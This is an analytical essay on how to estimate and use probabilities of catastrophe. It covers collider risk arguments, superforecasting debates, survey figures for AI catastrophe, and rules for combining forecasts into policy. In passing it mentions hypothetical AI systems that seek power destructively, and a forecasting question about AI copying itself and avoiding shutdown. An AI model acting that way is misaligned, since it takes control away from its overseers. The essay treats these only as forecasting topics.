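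A second argument helps if it can hold even when the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of each argument's flaws come from a shared theory, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. The black-hole study for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments. The first was that black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge that would let matter stop them. And if they were both stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted more work on the chance that all three arguments were wrong.

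### The risk after a flaw is a guess

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders "we really have very little idea" what it is. This number can determine the result. In the example that gave 2.1 percent, lowering the risk after a flaw from 20 percent to 1 percent reduces the total to 0.19 percent, and raising it to 50 percent increases the total to 5.1 percent. A critic could fairly complain that the result looks like a calculation but depends on a guess.

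The guess has some constraints. If an argument fails, the reader should return to what she had reason to believe without it, which is sometimes a base rate. Suppose someone in 1985 gave the Shuttle managers a 90 percent chance of being right and otherwise relied on the 1 in 50 failure rate of mature rockets. She would have put the risk at 0.2 percent, which is 200 times the managers' figure. For the asteroid and the Moon, the fallback is the 4.3 percent estimate from before the new observations. If those observations have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, the total probability of impact is about 1 in 23,000. An unprecedented disaster may have no such fallback, and people disagree about whether AI catastrophe has one.

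"Flawed" also has to mean the same thing in both places in the formula. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets, but most of those errors presumably did not reverse the spreadsheet's conclusion. If every error counts as a flaw, the risk given a flaw must be correspondingly low. For example, five years after the American collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they repaired the gap, the upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, far lower than before.

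Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but a probability near zero has little room to fall. If an argument puts a risk at 0.1 percent and has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the overall probability is between 0.09 percent and about 10.1 percent, depending on how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. The effect reverses near one, so a calculated 99.9 percent should usually come down.

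Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything. No argument can completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take an estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10 percent chance that it is right and the probability is one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million.

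*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public decisions about risk, defends rough estimates on practical grounds. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. This is a good reason to guess when a decision can't wait, but not to trust the guess to within a factor of five. An analyst who reports 2.1 percent should also report the 20 percent used to calculate it.

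### Yes-or-no questions and disasters of any size

The probability that a disaster will happen does not measure how bad it will be. Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, and his colleagues made this point in 2022 as part of an attack on superforecasting. *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, quotes them as calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to build survival functions, which give the chance that a loss will exceed each possible size.

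Suppose two forecasters each give a 5 percent chance to a war that kills more than a million people. One expects such a war to kill two million. The other agrees for 99 such wars in 100 but expects the remaining one to kill 600 million, the number that Tetlock and colleagues suggest for a war between America and China. The first forecaster's expected death toll is 100,000 and the second's is about 400,000. This fourfold difference is nearly as large as the fivefold difference between a 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of the same war, but the two forecasters will always get the same score on the yes-or-no question. Finding out who was right would take about 300 such wars. An organiser could add a question about wars that kill over 100 million, but the second forecaster would answer 0.05 percent, a probability too small for any tournament to test.

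Tetlock and colleagues reply that their programme never tried to estimate survival functions. It was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, and IARPA had deliberately left out very unlikely events. They compare the criticism to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30 percent because people still can't see predators miles away. But they accept that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They also say that nobody had tested superforecasting teams on such events or knew how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

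Tetlock and colleagues illustrate forecasting skill with hypothetical curves based roughly on tournament results. On these curves, superforecasters who warn of half of all events also raise false alarms in 16 percent of the cases where nothing happens. For ordinary forecasters, the false alarm rate is 31 percent. If the same skill carried over to events with a base rate of 1 percent, a superforecaster's warning would raise the probability to only 3.1 percent, and an ordinary forecaster's to 1.6 percent. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a president would have done differently in 2019 if briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. On the same curve, superforecasters who waited for evidence strong enough to justify that increase would warn of only about 7 percent of pandemics.

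Taleb and his colleagues would take strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, even if this meant many false alarms, but they accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues reply that sorting frivolous claims from serious ones requires a judgment about probability, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without that judgment, anybody with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They are right, but needing a probability doesn't mean that superforecasters are good at estimating it.

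Taleb and his colleagues prefer extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that produced the better rainfall forecasts in Allen and colleagues' comparison. It estimates the chance of very large events from the sizes of moderately large ones, which provide far more data than a yes-or-no record of catastrophes. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend checking a model of disasters against smaller, more common ones. Extreme value theory still assumes that the largest events follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. A nuclear war might not follow the pattern of earlier wars, so an estimate extrapolated from them needs its own allowance for the chance that the model is wrong.

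## What this means for estimates of AI catastrophe

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe from observed orbits or a record of past launches. The published figures are judgments, and for events by 2100 the medians of different groups run from 0.12 to 25 percent. Some of that spread comes from asking different people, and some from asking about different events:

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
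|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
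| 11 people concerned about AI | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment, no date given | 10% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

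The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1 percent, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the tournament's graph. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

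The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.0001 percent, a ratio of 200. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100.

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the results from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports that the median estimate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, and that the mean was 18.3 percent. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of respondents move from one to the other. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply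 than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest figures, from a panel survey in May and June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 10 percent for the rapid scenario is better compared with the 12 percent that experts in 2022 gave to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than with their 3 percent, which was for extinction. But the 12 percent did not assume rapid progress, and the two panels consisted of different people, so the figures don't show whether experts' concern rose or fell.

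Higher numbers often come from people who already work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the existential-risk field gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Other headline figures concern much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of 24 categories of risk, with a loss of 100 billion dollars being enough to count as a catastrophe.

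### Eight weeks of argument

The figures of 0.12 and 20 percent come from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, write and talk for eight weeks. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians does not estimate how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

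An existential catastrophe in this study meant extinction or a collapse without recovery. The study defined collapse very strictly, as at least a million years in which either world output stays below a trillion dollars a year or the population stays below a million. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. That fall was only partly due to the discussion. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the attention that politicians and the public had started to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*.

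The groups agreed on more than these medians show. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. A sceptic can therefore give a low probability for this century and still worry considerably about later ones.

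Both groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Even a very informative question leaves most of the gap between a concerned person and a sceptic in place. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a concerned person at 25 percent picks a question with a 20 percent chance of a "yes". She would drop to 6.2 percent after a yes and rise to 29.7 percent after a no. A sceptic at 1 percent picks a different question, also with a 20 percent chance of a yes. He would rise to 3.4 percent after a yes and drop to 0.4 percent after a no. Her estimate would remain higher than his whatever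 the two answers were.

### What the first 38 answers show

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. None of the correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk was significant either.

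The analysis could easily have missed a weak correlation. With 169 participants, it had about a one in four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, the more accurate ones tended to give lower estimates of long-run risk. But the tournament's results don't show whether the better forecasters favour 0.38 percent or 3 percent.

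The typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

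On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters made the larger error:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

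Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to have leaned more towards slow change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Shifting all their forecasts towards faster or slower change would therefore have improved them in one field and worsened them in the other.

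### One surprise at 2.3 percent

The olympiad result counts against the superforecasters. Suppose that events they rate at 2.3 percent happen either 2.3 percent of the time or 11.5 percent of the time, five times as often. The gold medal is five times as likely under the second possibility, so it multiplies the odds of that possibility by five. A reader who had given the second possibility a 10 percent chance should now give it 36 percent.

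But she also has to count the unlikely events that didn't happen. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.91, so sixteen of them cancel the effect of the medal. She should also remember that this forecast became famous because the unlikely outcome happened. If the superforecasters had correctly given 2.3 percent to ten separate outcomes among the 38 questions, there would still have been a 21 percent chance that at least one would happen, and commentators would then have written about that one.

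All four AI results favor the experts over the superforecasters, which is harder to dismiss. The product of the experts' probabilities for the four outcomes is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models probably drove all four outcomes. If the questions were so closely related that they amounted to one, the factor would be only about three.

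The medal is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to distrust low forecasts of extinction once powerful AI exists, because that risk depends on what the AI would do and how people would respond. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can substitute for human labour in general, arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts. (The comparison is rough, because the second question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.) So even if the surprises convinced every superforecaster that such AI was certain by 2070, their own answers imply that their median would rise four- or fivefold, to one-sixth of the experts' figure.

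The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes a direct test of a 1 percent forecast. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of 1.09 if he doesn't.

We will learn even less by waiting for the catastrophe questions to resolve. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' 2.13 percent over the experts' 12 percent by a factor of only 1.11. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2030, which both groups thought nearly certain, the factor for the extinction forecasts will be 1.0002.

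### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state must give people reasons they could accept when it limits their freedom. They argue that a bare probability isn't such a reason. If two people announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a record of good judgment. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

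Induction needs a reference class. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent. Political events are harder to classify, and AI extinction is harder still, since we can't infer from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. The adversarial collaboration supports their argument. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. This choice of reference class accounts for much of the disagreement. But the lack of a good reference class undermines very low estimates as much as high ones.

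Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can use theory to estimate the danger from asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and the system is purely physical. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some people have tried to break the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did for catastrophe by 2070. Hadshar lists his first four steps: advanced planning systems become feasible (65 percent), people have strong incentives to deploy them (80 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 percent), and some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent). The product is about 14 percent. Adding ten percentage points to each probability raises it to about 25 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 6 percent. Breaking the estimate into steps makes it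 easier to see where two people disagree, but each probability is still a judgment.

That leaves the forecaster's record, but the essay gives three obstacles to using it: skill at elections may not carry over to AI, long-range forecasts take too long to check, and scores hardly penalise overestimates of tiny risks. The last claim rests partly on the thought experiment about a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 percent, which exaggerates the difficulty. The other two are more convincing. The tournament's results support the first, since accuracy on 38 short-range questions had no detectable connection with long-range views.

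The tournament's organisers tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say about dates after 2030. Hadshar reports that people who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the best fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the best fifth of experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together. Their scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well they can predict the future of AI.

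Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that forecasters in future tournaments who are paid to predict the group's answer could start from the 2022 medians, which are now public. Estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned anything.

Their last premise is that the errors are probably overestimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can also signal commitment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this premise. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be. Karger and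 colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong, a temptation that sceptics face too.

### Replies, and reasons the numbers may be too low

Writing in a personal capacity, a product manager at Metaculus who had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute replied to the essay, defending probabilities as a way of being clear. Narayanan and Kapoor call some risks "negligible", a word readers will interpret differently. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which leaves open how much. Their essay does imply a threshold near 0.015 percent for calling oneself an optimist. When the head of a US regulator used that label because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent, they wrote that her estimate was about a thousand times too high for it.

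The reply also argues that numbers show how people would respond to news. In its example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. A cyberattack that uses AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises his only to 10.2 percent. But the first person's numbers are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1 percent chance and she would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, her estimate today should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she said. This supports the reply's general point, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had only said "negligible" and "worrying".

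The example from Metaculus's record is less relevant. Its forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Policymakers would have found that useful, but the probabilities were in the middle of the scale and the question resolved within months. The reply doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1 percent chance of extinction from a 5 percent one. Its better argument is that policymakers can use forecasts to identify the warning signs of a catastrophe without settling on its exact probability.

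Narayanan and Kapoor seem fairly close to that position. When they reposted the essay, they wrote that newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024, but also that quantitative forecasting is good in general. Narayanan advises the expert panel that produced the 2026 figures. No one appears to have replied to the repost in detail.

There are also reasons to think the estimates may be too low. Superforecasters gave too little probability to all four of the AI results above. Forecasters who imagine particular routes to disaster may leave some out, and people whose careers or savings depend on AI have a motive to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimation, but set them aside because, they say, the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for deciding who has to make the case in politics,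 but it isn't evidence about whether the true risk is above or below the published numbers. A reader therefore can't take the essay's list of upward biases as a reason to lower those numbers.

Superforecasters give some AI harms a high probability. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answer was 70 percent among superforecasters and 62 percent among experts. In 2022, the two groups disagreed about disasters many millions of times deadlier, for which there is no historical record to consult.

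### When the difference matters

If nobody can show that forecasters who say 1 percent are more reliable than those who say 5, someone with no reason to prefer either group might settle on 3 percent. Whether that differs in practice from 1 or 5 depends on the decision. It would be a mistake to treat the two estimates as equal, or to treat the risk as zero, since neither group said zero.

Take a measure that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe. What it saves on average is half the probability times the loss:

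| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Average saving at 1% | Average saving at 5% | The measure pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4% |

With a loss of 500, the measure is worth its cost at both 1 and 5 percent, so the decision doesn't require settling which probability is right. With a loss of 50, it does, because the measure is worth its cost only at 5 percent. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction fall on opposite sides of 0.4 percent, the break-even probability for a loss of 500. At the experts' 3 percent, the measure's expected benefit is 7.5 times its cost, and at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the benefit is slightly less than the cost.

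Many participants seem to have thought that their differing estimates fell on the same side of such thresholds. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

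A very large loss makes the cost of a measure almost irrelevant. If the loss is five million units, the measure is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 2.5 million, and no forecaster's record is a guide to risks that small. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that once the stakes are high enough, almost any probability will justify stopping AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

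That conclusion depends on the measure having no risks of its own. Suppose it halves a 1 percent risk but adds 0.3 percentage points through a side effect, such as driving the work into secret laboratories. The total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. But if the original risk was 0.5 percent, the total rises to 0.55 percent, and the measure does harm however large the loss is. When the stakes are enormous, what matters is therefore whether a policy raises or lowers the total risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI would raise it. But as one reader of their essay objected, if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim, they can't be confident of that either.

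### Forecasts that already include the response

A second reader of the essay pointed out another problem with using a published estimate as the starting risk. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because asteroids come whether or not anyone acts. But people build AI, and making it do what users want is part of making a product they will buy, so it is hard to say what the risk would be if nobody tried to reduce it.

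A forecast of extinction by 2100 includes the forecaster's guess about what governments and companies will do. Suppose she thinks the risk is 4 percent without strict regulation and 0.2 percent with it, and gives regulation a 95 percent chance. Her forecast is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%

which is close to the superforecasters' median. A minister who read only the 0.39 percent might decide that regulation wasn't worth the trouble, although the forecaster believes it removes 3.8 percentage points of risk.

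Some forecasters do reason this way. Some teams in the tournament argued that regulation would reduce the risk, and some of the experts on the 2026 panel expected early warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The concerned participants who lowered their estimates after AI began to get politicians' attention reasoned the same way. Anyone using a forecast to choose a policy should ask for two estimates, one assuming the policy is adopted and one assuming it isn't.

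### Averaging 0.1 percent and 10 percent

Suppose an official trusts two advisers equally, and one says 0.1 percent while the other says 10. The plain average is 5.05 percent. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root, gives

√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 1/95

or about 1 percent. With a loss of 50 in the earlier example, the measure pays under the first rule and not under the second, though the advisers haven't changed their minds. The same happens with the published medians:

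| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 0.38% and 3% (tournament, extinction) | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 0.12% and 20% (adversarial collaboration) | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The right rule depends on why the numbers differ. If the official thinks one adviser is right but doesn't know which, she should use the plain average. In 2,000 such cases, the lower figure would be correct in about 1,000, with one catastrophe expected among them, and the higher figure would be correct in the other 1,000, with 100 expected. The total is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05 percent. An estimate of 1.04 percent would imply only 21.

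Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging log-odds, so it suits forecasters who have much the same evidence and differ only through random error. On AI, forecasters still disagreed after months of discussion, and their disagreement seems to reflect two rival theories of how the world works more than random error around one value. That favours using the plain average of their probabilities when making a decision.

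Giving the two groups equal weight is also a choice. An official who gives the concerned group a 10 percent chance of being right and the sceptics 90 percent gets 2.1 percent from their estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. If she gives the concerned group only a 1 percent chance, she gets 0.32 percent. The plain average depends almost entirely on how much weight the highest credible estimate receives. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest estimate, and a single zero makes it zero. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero for extinction from AI.

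The estimate from the remaining 156 answers, from superforecasters and experts together, can depend heavily on the rule used to combine them. If an analyst converts the answers to yearly risks, combines those and carries the result forward to 2100, the geometric mean gives about 0.4 percent, the median 1 percent and the plain average about 9 percent. The median is a reasonable way to report what a typical participant thinks, and a few extreme answers can't distort it. But it doesn't reflect how far above or below it the other answers are, which matters a great deal when the loss would be large.

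### Ranges, and policies that suit all of them

A single average also hides information that an official could use. Suppose she is deciding whether to buy the measure that costs 1 and halves the risk of a loss of 50, and she thinks 0.1 and 10 percent are equally likely to be right. If she acts on the average of 5.05 percent, she buys the measure and gains 0.26 units on average. If she could first find out which adviser is right, she would buy it only when the risk was 10 percent, and would gain 0.75 units on average. Research that settled which estimate is right would therefore be worth up to 0.49 units, about half the price of the measure. She could not work this out from "5 percent" alone, which is a good reason to publish the range and the reasons behind it along with any average.

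Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Stronger security against cyberattacks, for example, prevents enough ordinary crime to be worth its cost, so people who put the risk of extinction at one in a million and people who put it at 10 percent can both support it. A government that adopts it also doesn't have to defend an estimate of the risk that it can't justify.

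Taken as the only test, however, their rule lets the lowest estimate decide everything. Imagine that the catastrophe would cost 500 units and that a government can afford only one of two policies. The first has no net cost and reduces the risk by a twentieth. The second costs 1 and reduces it by half:

| True risk | Net gain from the first policy | Net gain from the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025 | −0.75 |
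| 10% | 2.5 | 24 |

Only the first policy passes the test of helping when the risk is negligible. If the risk is 0.1 percent, choosing it over the second saves less than one unit. If the risk is 10 percent, the same choice loses 21.5. An official who thought the 10 percent figure had even a 5 percent chance of being right would do better with the second policy. The essay's reader was right to ask whether a policy should also have to help if the risk is high.

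A government can start without choosing between 1 and 5 percent if it acts in stages, paying for tests of dangerous AI abilities and deciding beforehand what it will do after each result. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, and they value forecasts of AI milestones because those forecasts can be checked. Test results could change the estimates of both groups in the adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would raise their estimates if they saw dangerous abilities demonstrated in practice. The concerned group would lower theirs if years of further progress passed without such abilities appearing.
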